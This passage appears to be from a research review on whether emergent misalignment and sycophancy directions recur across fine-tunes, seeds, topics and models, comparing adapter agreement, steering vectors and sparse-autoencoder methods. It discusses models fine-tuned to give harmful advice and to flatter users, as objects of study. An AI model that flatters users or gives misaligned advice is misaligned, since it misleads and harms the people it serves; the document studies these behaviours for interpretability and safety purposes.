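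I think the test scores suggest a further explanation. The starting model solved 94.0% of a set of school maths problems, and it solved 93.7% after online GRPO and 93.3% after online DAPO. These runs barely changed the measured skill, so their deltas may have had no common improvement to share. SFT lowered the score to 87.6%, so the direction it shares with RFT and RIFT could reflect the larger model's way of writing solutions more than any ability to solve them. Similarly, if one model wrote all the training answers for a set of sycophantic fine-tunes, a direction that recurs across them might capture that model's style rather than sycophancy.

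### Changing the training data

A direction is more likely to correspond to a behaviour if it recurs when models learn that behaviour from different data. The best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, where Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a misalignment direction from one fine-tune to reduce misalignment in fine-tunes with other data sets and higher-rank adapters.

Nadaf measured the agreement directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using three adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. After he removed a component common to all three, their shifts in hidden states had an average agreement of 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 over 24 layers. The same procedure gave 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. This is higher than the 0.014 expected by chance for random vectors because removing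 a common component makes even unrelated shifts somewhat similar.

Random adapters are still a weak control, because all three data sets consist of advice, and fine-tunes on good medical, financial and sports advice might also shift the hidden states in similar ways. Three harmless fine-tunes would make a better control. The three adapters were also trained on different data and weren't retrained with new seeds, so the 0.90 doesn't measure how much the seed matters.

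Another of Nadaf's results shows why a harmless control is important. He measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of prepared misaligned answers. Bad data from four topics raised it by 128 nats (units of natural logarithm), but harmless data from four topics raised it by 115. Most of the increase was therefore not due to bad advice. The difference was much clearer when the models wrote their own answers, of which 26.9% were misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data.

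The same problem appears at the first training step. Nadaf compared each data set's first update with the gradient that would make misaligned answers more likely relative to good ones. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary chat, and about 0.000003 for a random direction. Insecure code did push harder towards misalignment than the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. So early updates on any real text have something in common, and a recurring component may reflect only that.

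The evidence from the weights is weaker. Nadaf reports that a fine-tune's update is concentrated roughly a hundredfold in the eight-dimensional write subspace he built from the three adapters. If he is comparing with chance (8/5,120), the subspace holds about 16% of the update, which is substantial but still a minority.

### Why training might favour a general direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed an explanation for this recurrence at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A model can learn to give bad advice about medicine alone only if training includes a penalty that discourages changes on other topics. Without the penalty, it learns a general tendency to be misaligned. They found that this general solution reaches a lower loss for a weight change of the same size and is more stable under added noise.

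Suppose a general direction is twice as efficient as a narrow one, so that moving a distance of 1 along it lowers the loss as much as moving 2 along the narrow one. If the loss falls linearly at first, the slope along the general direction is twice as steep, and gradient descent starts out moving twice as far along it. If the pretrained model determines these slopes, runs with different seeds and topics should consistently learn the general direction.

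The same could hold for sycophancy. Agreeing with users about everything may be easier to learn than agreeing with them only about geography. But the explanation depends on which general tendencies a model already has, so the results for misalignment don't establish that it applies to sycophancy.

### Conflicting evidence from Llama

Hunter studied six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Three came from the group whose adapters Nadaf used and were trained on the same three topics (medicine, finance and sports). A fourth came from another group that had repeated the medical fine-tune. Hunter trained the other two, one on answers full of profanity and one on malicious answers. Hunter then extracted a steering vector from each model and compared the vectors' directions.

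The two medical vectors had a cosine of 0.85, which is encouraging because two groups had trained the models independently. The finance and sports vectors had a cosine of 0.75 with each other, but their cosines with the medical vectors were near zero or negative. The average medical vector was 100.2 degrees from the average of the profanity and malicious vectors. Hunter concludes that there are at least three independent kinds of misalignment.

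Hunter's results differ most from Nadaf's for medicine, finance and sports, where Nadaf found an agreement of 0.90. Differences in model family, model size or the way they derived their vectors could explain this. Hunter's introduction also contradicts the results section. The introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60 to 80% of the similarities, while the results section rejects a shared core.

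An angle of 100.2 degrees is also not quite consistent with independence, because two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are usually within about one degree of perpendicular. Something systematic must account for the extra ten degrees between the two averages, and it may be a difference in how the models were trained. Hunter made both the profanity and the malicious model, and no other group repeated them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of misalignment from that of the training procedure.

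The steering results are also evidence against fully separate mechanisms. Hunter's vectors scored 57 to 64% for effectiveness on the other group's models, even though they were nearly perpendicular to some of those models' own vectors. The other group's vectors scored only 12 to 15% on Hunter's models. Directions at a large angle to each other can have overlapping effects, as with the two vectors that Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared.

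### Redrawing the examples is not retraining

Some papers report stability over seeds when only the choice of prompts has changed. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, test this for a steering method that they apply to sycophancy, among other behaviours. The method uses sparse autoencoders at several layers and works as follows:

1. Find pairs of features in successive layers that are active on the same prompt and have similar directions.
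2. Keep up to 30 pairs that are more common in prompts with the target behaviour than in contrasting prompts.
3. At each layer, average the directions of the features in these pairs, and add a multiple of the result to the hidden states.

On multiple-choice questions where the user states a preference, the method lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.057 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.156 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was the only one of the nine methods compared that reduced sycophancy in Gemma while keeping the text fluent. In Llama, a method that steers individual attention heads produced a larger reduction of 0.356.

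Saadatinia and colleagues report that drawing new contrasting examples with different seeds left the vectors and their effects unchanged. The model's weights and the autoencoders stayed the same throughout. Each vector is an average of feature directions from a fixed list, so it changes only when the method selects different features. The result is useful for steering that model, but it doesn't show whether retraining would produce the same direction.

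Even without autoencoders, redrawing examples gives stable directions once there are enough of them. Suppose the true difference in means is δ and each class has covariance C. With n examples per class, random error adds a squared length of about 2·tr(C)/n, where tr(C) is the total variance over all dimensions. Two independent draws then have a cosine of about

‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2·tr(C)/n)

If the total variance is 50 times ‖δ‖², the cosine is 0.5 with 100 examples per class and 0.99 with 10,000. The same calculation applies if δ mostly reflects the length of the answers, so a high cosine here shows that the sample is large enough but doesn't show that the direction represents sycophancy.

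With the model fixed, changing the topic is a harder test. Nadaf's subspaces for reckless versus careful writers had an average overlap of 0.51 between four topics, against a chance level of 0.0008. The subspaces for writing style overlapped by 0.80. Style recurred more reliably than the trait he was looking for, which is a reason to include a style contrast in any similar test for sycophancy.

None of the studies discussed here compared the weight-delta subspaces of sycophantic models trained with different seeds. Carneiro repeated sycophancy training with different seeds, but the result that recurred was the mismatch between a persona vector and the model's scored behaviour. It is therefore unknown whether even the top write direction for sycophancy stays the same when the seed changes.
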